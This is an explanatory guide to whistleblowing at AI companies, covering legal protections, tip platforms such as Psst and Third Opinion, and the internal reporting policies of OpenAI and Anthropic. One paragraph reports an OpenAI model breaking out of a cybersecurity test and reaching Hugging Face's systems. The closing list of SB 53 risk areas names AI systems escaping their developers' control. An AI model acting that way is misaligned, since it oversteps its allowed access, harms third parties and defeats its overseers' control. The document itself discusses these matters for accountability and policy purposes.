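# Whistleblowing at AI and technology companies: what can be reported, to whom, and with what protection

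## What is a whistleblowing channel, and what makes a report protected?

Whistleblowing is when current or former workers disclose wrongdoing inside an organisation to a person or body that may be able to act on it. At an AI or technology company, the wrongdoing might be fraud, misuse of personal data, or the release of a product that staff know to be dangerous. A whistleblowing channel is a route for receiving such reports, such as a telephone hotline, a web form or a designated official. Companies, public authorities and independent groups all run channels.

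Whistleblowers often face retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to them because of a report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and at least a fifth lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate, but only for some reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. Many statutes don't protect a person who exposes immoral but lawful conduct, even though that person is also a whistleblower in ordinary speech.

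### Who receives reports

An employee can report a problem to their manager, who may be able to fix it the same day but may also be the cause of it. Many larger employers also run an internal hotline or reporting office, so that staff can report a problem without going through their own managers. Outside the company, employees can go to regulators and law-enforcement agencies, which can investigate and impose penalties, or to legislators, who can hold hearings and change the law.

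Lawyers and support groups help the reporter decide what to do and cope with the consequences, but they have no power to correct the wrongdoing. The *Contact Hub*, a directory from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), lists several of them. AIWI is a non-profit that assists insiders at the companies building the most capable AI systems. One of the listed groups, the British charity Protect, advises on roughly 3,000 cases a year. Finally, the press and the public can put pressure on a company, but they cannot keep the information contained once it is out.

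Whistleblowers tend to move from internal channels towards external ones. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the final reports went to someone outside it. These figures probably exaggerate how often people report externally, because the cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, which would rarely include a problem that a manager quietly fixed. The evidence for the outward movement itself is stronger. Beri and Baker note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern in 2019, in research that did not rely on famous cases.

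### The questions that decide protection

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and the rules elsewhere differ by country, but most of them depend on the same few facts. Gantt, a Harvard Law School student writing on the labour-law site OnLabor, says a legislature has to choose which workers to protect, which disclosures to cover, and who can receive them. How the whistleblower obtained the information can also matter.

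In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco runs a safety test on a new model and finds that it will help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. Management releases the model anyway and tells customers that the model passed the test. The engineer concludes that this claim violates false advertising law. She describes the test result in a letter to the state Attorney General, and the company fires her.

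The main law in her favour is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw). It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who gives a government agency information that she has "reasonable cause to believe" discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She does not have to be right, as long as her belief is reasonable. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, explains this standard as what a reasonable person of similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. If a court finds her belief reasonable, the firing was unlawful, and the company owes her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies.

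Suppose instead that she is an unpaid outside researcher whom the company invited to probe the model for weaknesses. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so it no longer covers her, and the company can cut off her access. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for national whistleblower laws, also covers self-employed people, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach through work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements to accommodate contractors and third parties.

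In some American states, an employer can argue that even an employee is unprotected if reporting problems is part of her job, as it is for safety testers. California rules out that argument, since section 1102.5 applies whether or not disclosure is among the employee's duties.

If she still had her job and the company released the model without saying anything about the test, she would have a danger to report but no violation, unless some rule forbade releasing a model that failed. Section 1102.5 protects a report only if it concerns a suspected breach of law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider a similar case and call the illegality highly uncertain, even though the company in their case misrepresents its test results. They doubt that a fired employee would have any legal recourse. They were writing before SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, added protection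 for some reports of catastrophic risk in January 2026.

The same facts could produce a different result elsewhere. New York protects private-sector employees who report certain dangers to public health and safety. The British government's guidance page *Whistleblowing for employees* lists danger to someone's health and safety as a separate ground from crime and other law-breaking. It excludes personal grievances such as bullying, unless the particular case is in the public interest.

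An otherwise sound report can lose protection if it goes to the wrong recipient. Section 1102.5 covers disclosures to government and law-enforcement agencies, to people with authority over the employee, and to colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the violation. It also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. It does not cover the engineer's letter if she sends it to a newspaper. The European directive protects public disclosure if the reporter has already gone to the authorities, directly or after trying the internal channel, and seen no appropriate action within the time allowed. It also protects public disclosure if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or stand little chance of success. Ganz and Koch favour strong protections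 but advise American legislators against including public disclosure because it would be without precedent in the United States.

The directive frees reporters from liability for obtaining information unless the way they obtained it was itself a crime. The engineer in the example learned of the result by running the test herself. She would have less protection if she had logged in with a colleague's password to read it. In California, what she hands over matters too, because Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. A plain description of the failed test is therefore much safer for her than a copy of the model's code, which would let the company argue that it fired her for disclosing the code.

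### Anonymity, confidentiality and privilege

A reporter is anonymous when the recipient does not know who she is. A report is confidential, as Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* explains, when she gives her name on condition that the recipient will not reveal it without her consent. Even if the recipient keeps that promise, the details of the report may point to the one team that knew them. An anonymous reporter does not have to rely on the promise, but it is harder to ask her follow-up questions. If she is later demoted, she may also have no document linking her to the report, and so no easy way to show why she was demoted. Under the directive, an anonymous reporter who is later identified keeps full protection, but each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

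Legal privilege generally allows a client to keep communications with a lawyer out of court proceedings if they were made to obtain legal advice. A listener who is not acting as the reporter's lawyer cannot offer it. AIWI warns people who write to it for guidance that the conversation is not privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings, and advises them to leave out the details of their concern. Some of the groups in its directory offer privileged consultations.

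A company's lawyers act for the company, so an employee who confides in them should not expect to hold the attorney-client privilege. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) criticised OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through the legal team that would also have to defend the company against the complaint. Privilege can also work against a whistleblower, because section 1102.5 leaves employers free to keep documents such as a memo from the company's lawyers about the failed test confidential.

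None of this determines whether a report is a protected disclosure, and neither does a recipient's willingness to listen. AIWI tells insiders that most support organisations will help someone who is unsure whether anyone broke a law, as long as the concern involves the public interest. A journalist may take the same view, but support from either does not stop an employer from firing the source.

Protecting a whistleblower does not guarantee that anyone will act on the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays for useful tips, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. An award requires a successful penalty, so the small number of awards does not mean that staff ignored the other tips, although critics have called the programme badly understaffed. An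 agency that receives a report about AI may also have nobody who can judge it, so Ganz and Koch want receiving agencies to have technical experts available.

### Two kinds of breach of contract

In whistleblowing, "breach of contract" can refer to two unrelated things. The reporter may be accused of breaching a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing the employer's confidential information, because her report shares some. Or the report may accuse the company of breaking a promise to customers, staff or the public, such as a promise to hold back any model that failed a safety test.

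Whether a reporter has breached her non-disclosure agreement (NDA) depends largely on whether her report is a protected disclosure. Under the British guidance, a confidentiality clause is not valid if it tries to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Similarly, a person who reports in line with the European Union's directive does not break any restriction on disclosure, so long as she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. The directive leaves classified information to separate rules. An engineer whose report doesn't qualify for another reason, such as being sent to the wrong recipient, may still be bound by the NDA.

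A report that a company ignored its own release policy may not be protected by itself, because Section 1102.5 refers to statutes, rules and regulations but doesn't list private contracts or voluntary safety pledges. The case for protection is stronger if the broken promise also deceived someone whom the law protects. AIWI suggests that large discrepancies between a company's public statements and what happens inside it may be a matter for the SEC.

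Both meanings can apply to one report. The engineer may have to reveal test results that her NDA covers to show that the company broke its release policy. Employers and staff can then give opposing accounts of what happened. For example, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, the company cited its policies on sensitive information and the researchers called that a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

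### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI companies became prominent in whistleblowing policy in spring 2024. In May, news broke that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they signed sweeping non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company. On 4 June, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies developing the most advanced AI systems.

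Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

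Its argument starts from who holds the information. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the employer. Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this, the signatories wrote, because it deals with lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

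1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and do not withhold earned financial benefits from people who criticise it.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
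4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. The European directive puts the recipients of reports in a similar order, but it applies to breaches of EU law, while the letter concerned risk in general. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

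The point about illegality grew stronger in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw this and told a government body, and find it unclear whether any law would have protected her. Breaking into another company's computers is generally a crime, but she would have reported a weakness in a test before any break-in happened.

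AIWI thinks insiders underestimate how much existing law protects them. A company that knowingly leaves out reasonable safeguards might be liable under computer-crime statutes that don't mention AI, and a report of that conduct could qualify for protection under section 1102.5. This argument would leave fewer reports unprotected, but an engineer would have to find the right statute before she speaks and hope that a court later agrees with her reading.

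Bullock and Arnold support protecting reports of danger, but warn that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. They would protect only reports of substantial and specific dangers, made inside the company or to appropriate officials, and they accept that warnings about highly speculative harms would probably go unprotected.

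## What do independent tip platforms accept, and what do they refuse?

An AI company employee who can't tell whether the law would protect her report can still take it to one of several independent services, which belong to neither a government nor an AI company. Public bodies such as the European Union's AI Office also run online reporting tools.

Psst, a non-profit that began in 2024, runs an encrypted deposit box called the Safe. AIWI's *Third Opinion* puts insiders' questions to outside experts. Whistleblower Aid, a group of American lawyers, represents insiders from technology companies and government, who can contact it through its *SecureDrop* page. WHISPeR, described in AIWI's *Whisper*, mainly defends people who have exposed secret government programmes. The Signals Network offers help to people whose information has already led to press reports, according to *How our organization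 supports whistleblowers*. Newsrooms such as The Intercept, an American investigative outlet, receive material directly from sources.

Their terms compare as follows:

| Service | Who may use it | What it accepts | What it refuses | Must the user give a name? | Who can read the submission | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psst's Safe | Insiders at any organisation, with priority for tech and US government workers | Non-public information or concerns of public interest, even if incomplete | Ordinary workplace disputes; bulk dumps of documents | No | Psst's lawyers | Legal advice now, a wait for a matching deposit, or storage |
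| AIWI's Third Opinion | People working on frontier AI, and lawyers or journalists helping them | General questions about a concern that is not yet public | Confidential information; anything that identifies the person or employer | No | AIWI staff, then experts who accept confidentiality terms | Answers from experts, often after some weeks |
| Whistleblower Aid | Insiders in companies and government | Claims of waste, fraud, abuse or illegality | Classified information; cases with no suspected law-breaking | Not at first, but before any legal advice | Whistleblower Aid | An offer to represent the sender, or a refusal and deletion |
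| WHISPeR | Mainly national security, intelligence and law-enforcement whistleblowers | Requests for legal defence, including from suspected leakers | Classified information; purely corporate cases are a poor fit | Not at first contact | WHISPeR's legal team | Free representation in the cases it takes |
| The Signals Network | People whose information led to published reports | Requests for legal, psychological and security support | No fixed list; it selects case by case | No published rule | Its protection team | Support tailored to the person |
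| SecureDrop at The Intercept | Anyone in government or the private sector | Messages and documents about unethical, illegal or harmful conduct | Material that is not newsworthy | No | Reporters | Reporters may reply, investigate and publish |

### The Psst Safe

Psst opened the Safe in January 2025. Jennifer Gibson, the lawyer who co-founded the group, told TIME that she wanted to overcome the "first mover problem". Several people at a company may share a worry without finding out, because nobody wants to risk a career by speaking first. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that companies have also been dividing up information internally. As a result, one employee may know too little to make a case alone. The Safe is meant to solve both problems through information escrow, in which a third party keeps a report sealed until someone else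 submits a similar one.

A deposit works like this:

1. The depositor opens the site on a personal device. Psst tells anyone on a work device or network to leave and clear the browser's stored data, since the employer may already have logged the visit.
2. She describes her concern and can tag it with the name of the organisation, her department and the type of concern.
3. Her browser encrypts the description before sending it. Psst's database holds only the scrambled text, and only the legal team has the key that unlocks it.
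4. The company name and area of work stay unencrypted, so that the lawyers can look for related deposits without opening them.
5. She chooses what Psst may do with the deposit.

She has three choices. She can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, and Psst aims to reply within three business days, according to its *Safe* page. She can ask Psst to leave the deposit sealed unless a related one arrives. If one does, a lawyer opens both to confirm the match and contacts each depositor separately, and neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to act as a group. Or she can store a dated note for herself, in case she wants to act on it later.

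Someone who picks either of the first two options confirms that she is seeking legal advice, so that privilege applies. Someone who stores a note for later doesn't ask for advice, so the note's legal status is less certain. Psst promises that nobody will see the note, but its general description of the Safe says that the legal team has the key to every deposit. A stored note therefore appears to stay private only if the lawyers choose not to open it.

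Psst suggests judging whether a concern is in the public interest by asking if it connects to a larger financial, governmental or social issue, such as fraud, illegal activity or a danger to public safety. If the facts are already public, a deposit has to add significantly to them. Psst usually refers disputes with a bad manager, or discrimination that isn't systemic, to employment lawyers or worker advocacy groups. It encourages people who are unsure to make a deposit anyway. The engineer whose model failed its safety test would probably qualify even if her company had broken no law, because Psst has significant experience with lawful but dangerous conduct, according to AIWI's *Psst* profile.

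Psst welcomes US government workers, but neither its FAQ nor the Safe's entry screens contain a rule on classified information. In AIWI's directory, the *Psst.org* listing tells users to leave classified government information, and all attachments, out of a first message. The directory's older profile lists cases involving classified information as a poor fit. An employee working on a defence contract who went straight to the Safe would see neither warning.

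Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. One request came from Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp who has since sued its owner, Meta. Gibson told GIJN that most people had wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and that matching had connected at least one employee's concern with a colleague's. Matches are unlikely with 55 deposits spread over many employers, so the Safe has so far worked mainly as a way to reach a lawyer.

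The legal team's key is also a weakness because, as TIME pointed out, an opponent could sue Psst to obtain it. Psst says it would fight any such attempt, and privilege should help in court, but it wouldn't stop someone who ignores the law. A website is also slightly easier to attack than an encrypted messaging app such as Signal, because the user has to trust the server that delivers the page. An intruder could also read the unencrypted labels and learn that someone in a particular department had made a deposit, which could be enough to identify a member of a small team.

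Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes that would match reports without lawyers. In the design Trapp describes for the lab, the depositor's device encrypts the report, splits it into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Each server releases its fragment only once enough reports name the same company and subject. The recipient needs most of the fragments to rebuild a report and a private key to read it, so before a match a lawyer would have no complete report to unlock, even under a court order. Psst has been recruiting an engineer to build the next version of the Safe, according to its *About US* page, and its lawyers still compare deposits by hand.

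### Third Opinion

Some insiders are not ready to report anything because they don't know whether what they have seen is a problem. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion for them in December 2024. OAISIS argued in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) that insiders lacked a safe way to get an outside view, since asking a friend or an expert directly could expose them.

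The user submits a question over Tor, a network that conceals where an internet connection comes from, and gets a login to check back later. AIWI staff arrange an anonymous call to refine the question and then look for independent experts, whom the user can suggest. Before seeing the question, the experts must agree to keep it confidential, though they may let it inform their own research. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

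The subjects range from shutdown mechanisms and misleading marketing to lobbying and non-disparagement agreements. The question must not contain confidential information or anything that would reveal the user or the employer. AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out who wrote it.

AIWI illustrates this with Tom, an employee of the fictional Omega AI Labs, who notices that his company doesn't publish its model tests. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After a call with AIWI, he instead asks what should determine whether any lab publishes such tests, when a lab should withhold them, and what other leading labs have done. The experts answer in general terms, and Tom applies their answers to his own company.

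This restriction lets an employee get advice without saying anything her NDA might prohibit. It also means a data breach or court order would expose very little, which matters because conversations with AIWI are not privileged.

The drawback is that the experts never see the evidence. The engineer could ask what kind of result in a cyberattack test should stop a release, but she could not show them her result and ask whether it was bad enough. AIWI warns that a vague question may get generic answers or none, and that a very specific one may identify her. If only one company has ever had the problem, there may be no safe way to describe it. AIWI also doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

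Third Opinion does not investigate companies or forward reports. If the answers leave the user worried, AIWI can introduce her to a group whose lawyers can hear the confidential details under privilege. AIWI's Contact Hub lets her compare such groups by topic, country and fees. According to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI can also connect those lawyers with the experts who answered her question, where the law allows, since few whistleblower lawyers know much about AI.

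### Groups that offer legal help

About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases concern technology, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* profile. Its past clients include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents. A first message can be anonymous and goes through SecureDrop, a system for exchanging messages and files over Tor. Whistleblower Aid asks senders to describe the wrongdoing in chronological order, name those responsible, and say how they learned of it and whom they have already told.

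Whistleblower Aid requires prospective clients to prove their identity and sign a retainer, the contract under which its lawyers agree to represent them. It won't give legal advice to anyone whose identity it hasn't verified, although it treats even the messages of people it turns away as privileged. Psst lets anonymous depositors consult its lawyers, so an engineer who wants advice but won't give her name would have to choose Psst.

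Whistleblower Aid can refuse any case. It usually tells the sender within two weeks and deletes her messages thirty days after that notice. Deletion protects her if someone later breaks into the servers, but it also destroys a dated record that she raised the concern. AIWI lists cases with no suspected law-breaking as out of scope, but it doesn't require a clear violation. The engineer's suspicion of false advertising would probably be enough. A colleague who thought the company was acting lawfully but recklessly might have a better chance with Psst.

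WHISPeR, the Whistleblower and Source Protection Program, does not solicit or accept classified information, but it gladly represents people suspected of disclosing it. A lawyer can defend someone accused of leaking a document without first receiving a copy from the client. WHISPeR's clients have included Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Daniel Hale, who worked in the US drone programme. AIWI considers it a poor fit for purely corporate whistleblowers, so it would be more useful to someone building AI for an intelligence agency than to the engineer with the failed safety test.

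The Signals Network usually gets involved after publication, because it defines a whistleblower as someone whose information a media organisation has already used in published reports. An engineer who had only written to the state Attorney General would not meet this definition. The organisation can provide the people it selects with lawyers, psychological support, temporary safe housing and money. People can contact it through Signal or encrypted email, and its *We want to hear from you* page also invites journalists to seek help for their sources. The organisation treats communications with clients seeking legal advice as privileged, but other information only as confidential.

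### Newsrooms

News organisations run their own SecureDrop servers, so a source can use the same software to reach a lawyer or a reporter. The Intercept invites people in government or the private sector to share evidence of behaviour they believe is unethical, illegal or damaging to the public interest. It accepts documents and messages, and its reporters can reply without learning who the source is. Because the exchange stays on The Intercept's own server, no outside company holds a record of who wrote to whom.

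The Intercept has published no rule against accepting classified material, and its founders created it partly to report on Snowden's disclosures. Sending such material can still be illegal even if a newsroom is willing to accept it. Attorney-client privilege does not cover what a source tells a reporter, and The Intercept suggests speaking to a lawyer before approaching a journalist. *Whistleblower Survival Tips*, from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, gives similar advice for any disclosure, partly because privilege can then protect the planning.

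### Why services turn reports away

Tip platforms refuse classified information most strictly, because receiving it can endanger the recipient as well as the source. Whistleblower Aid says nobody should ever send it classified material, and warns that both the source and the recipient of leaked classified or confidential information may face prosecution or legal liability. *Speaking up from within the government* (Protect Democracy, 2026), a guide for public employees, lists serious criminal charges among the risks of disclosure. Even the Pentagon's own complaints service, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Hotline*, cannot take classified information through its public website and has separate secure routes for it.

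Privilege explains some of the other rules. AIWI has to keep confidential facts out of Third Opinion because it has no privilege to protect them. Psst's lawyers can offer privilege, but they need a way to contact the depositor, even if only an email address that doesn't reveal her name.

Many requests fail because the groups are small. The Signals Network received 151 requests in 2024 and supported 40 whistleblowers that year, according to slides by its executive director, Halgand-Mishra (2025). Requests had already reached 443 when she gave her talk in 2025, and the organisation's annual budget was about $1 million. Psst had five employees in August 2025. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that has defended whistleblowers for over 40 years, turns away small-scale issues that don't raise a serious public concern.

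Services also need to know that a tip is genuine. An anonymous message could come from a competitor or a prankster, and GIJN reported that AI has made leaked documents easier to forge. Whistleblower Aid partly addresses this by checking sources' identities, but this means one more organisation knows the source's name.

The Harvard lab has tried to prove that someone works at a company without learning who she is. In one prototype that Trapp describes, the tool generates a random grocery list, and the employee emails it from her work account to her personal one. To the employer, the email looks like an ordinary shopping list. The company's mail server automatically signs the message digitally. The employee then uploads the email, and the tool checks the signature and issues a credential confirming that she has an account at the company.

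Another prototype checks whether the user is connected to the company's network and disguises the connection as a visit to a popular website. Using it would conflict with Psst's advice to stay off work networks, and the disguise would not hide the connection from monitoring software on the user's own device. Neither method can show that the report is true, so a lawyer or reporter would still have to check it.

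### Does encryption keep a source safe?

Encryption prevents outsiders from reading a message in transit or in a database, but it cannot help if the employer's software records the screen while the source is typing. Whistleblower Aid warns that SecureDrop will not protect anyone whose computer is already compromised or who is already under surveillance. It suggests that such people buy a cheap new computer with cash and run Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces. Using Tor at the office can also expose a source, because the only Tor user on a company network stands out.

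Using AI to write the message can also expose the source. The Signals Network warns that using AI to write a request for support is not secure and may endanger legal privilege. AIWI recommends using a language model to disguise the source's writing style, but one that runs entirely on the source's own computer, so that no AI company receives the text.

A larger problem is that an employer may not need the message to identify its source. In August 2019, The Intercept examined all seven indictments over alleged leaks of restricted government documents since Donald Trump had become president. Investigators had used workplace computers, records of who opened which files, and search histories. They had also found Signal and WhatsApp messages that defendants had left on their phones, where encryption in transit did not protect them. These cases show how investigators can identify someone without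 breaking any encryption, but not how often sources get caught, since a source who escaped detection would not appear among them.

Companies can run similar searches. OpenAI's security staff feed news articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and emails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. AIWI counts the report among 16 recent cases in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists, and concludes that investigators can sometimes narrow down who an anonymous source is or identify them.

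If only five people saw the failed safety test's result, an article that quotes it narrows the possible sources to those five, however carefully the engineer sent it. Acting as a group can help. Gibson told TIME that when several former Microsoft employees disclosed the company's AI work for oil companies, Microsoft could not immediately tell who the sources were. That protection is weaker when everyone in the group comes from the same small team. A second report from one of the engineer's four colleagues might make her account more credible, but the company would still have only five people to question.

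## What can staff report through an AI company's own channels?

The engineer whose model failed its safety test would probably complain inside her company before trying any outside service. Whether the company's channel accepts her complaint depends on a policy that outsiders often cannot read. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and greatly expanded it in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025 and set further rules for its channel in 2026. The two companies' terms compare as follows:

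| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Breaches of law or company policy, workplace dangers, and AI safety concerns that breach nothing | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; separate policies, unpublished as of December 2025, cover other misconduct |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
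| Who receives reports | For misconduct, a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security staff or a hotline; for safety concerns, Compliance or the hotline if ordinary discussion fails | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Protection promised | No retaliation for good-faith reports made internally or to public authorities | No retaliation for reports of noncompliance |
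| Main omissions | A deadline for reviewing safety concerns; a right of appeal | Dangers that do not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy |

### How OpenAI handles reports

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or endangering workplace health and safety. It includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of AI safety policies, but not purely personal disputes. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Weak safeguards, gaps in testing and risks from a model's new abilities qualify, even if nobody has broken a rule. The engineer could therefore use OpenAI's channel to report a release that was dangerous but lawful.

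When OpenAI receives a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report should normally hear back within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, the company may contact them again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting.

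OpenAI gives a safety concern only a review, which it does not consider a formal investigation. The Compliance team consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the appropriate people have already made a business decision. OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

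If executives knew about the failed test and released the model anyway, Compliance could close the engineer's safety concern without deciding whether the release was dangerous. She would have a better claim to an investigation if she also reported the false statement to customers as a suspected breach of advertising law. Someone who suspects a breach of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models, has a similar choice between reporting a safety concern and reporting misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct.

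OpenAI staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline the company introduced in April 2024. The company can send questions back through the hotline, and says it has no access to data that would identify the sender. Contractors who work for an outside firm should go to that firm first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers subtle treatment, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could use this exception to defend a harsh review that followed a report. The policy also allows staff to go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company. Outside the EU, it does not extend this to journalists or tip platforms, and it lists media leaks as misconduct. So the people who receive safety complaints may also receive complaints about leakers.

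### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. In the version AIWI described, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president.

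In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic commits to giving staff a choice of recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, so without this choice, an employee who thought a release had broken the RSP might have to complain to the person who approved it.

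Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board and may tell the public.

The channel's restriction to reports of noncompliance is harder to work around. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models and explain why it considers those risks justified. The company must also follow the safeguards described in these reports, or track and report any changes. An employee who discovers that the company dropped a safeguard without reporting the change can report noncompliance. An employee who thinks the company described a risk accurately but should not accept it may have no noncompliance to report, because the RSP usually leaves that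 judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, that employee could raise the disagreement as a safety concern.

Anthropic gives its staff a good way to spot noncompliance. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Both groups can compare their version with the public one and object if Anthropic has left out something outsiders would need to judge the risk.

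People outside the company can use other channels. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, rewards for finding flaws, and an email address for safety problems. The outside researcher from the earlier example could use these to report the model's behavior, but they are not designed for complaints about management.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

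In January 2026, AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Google said it had a public policy and pointed to its Code of Conduct. It added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as publishing a policy. AIWI wants companies to publish who may report, what they may report, how the company investigates and how long it takes. A clear code of conduct may still leave some of this to internal documents. Without those documents, an outsider cannot tell how Google DeepMind would handle a report of a lawful but dangerous release. AIWI's comparison does not include Microsoft.

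Employees of these companies may be able to read the internal policies, but some are reluctant to look for them. One respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey said it felt uncomfortable to ask about whistleblowing procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took whistleblowing training. If a policy is public, employees can read it without alerting anyone.

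### The internal channel that California requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These developers train the most powerful AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The channel must be open to employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors have no right to use it because lawmakers removed them from the bill's whistleblower provisions before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. OpenAI goes further than the law requires by opening its hotline to all its personnel.

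SB 53's whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the channel to accept reports from employees who believe in good faith either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. Ganz and Koch summarise a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

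The danger must also arise in certain ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists four areas that the law covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks that an AI system carries out autonomously
- murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI system acting autonomously
- an AI system escaping the control of its developer or users

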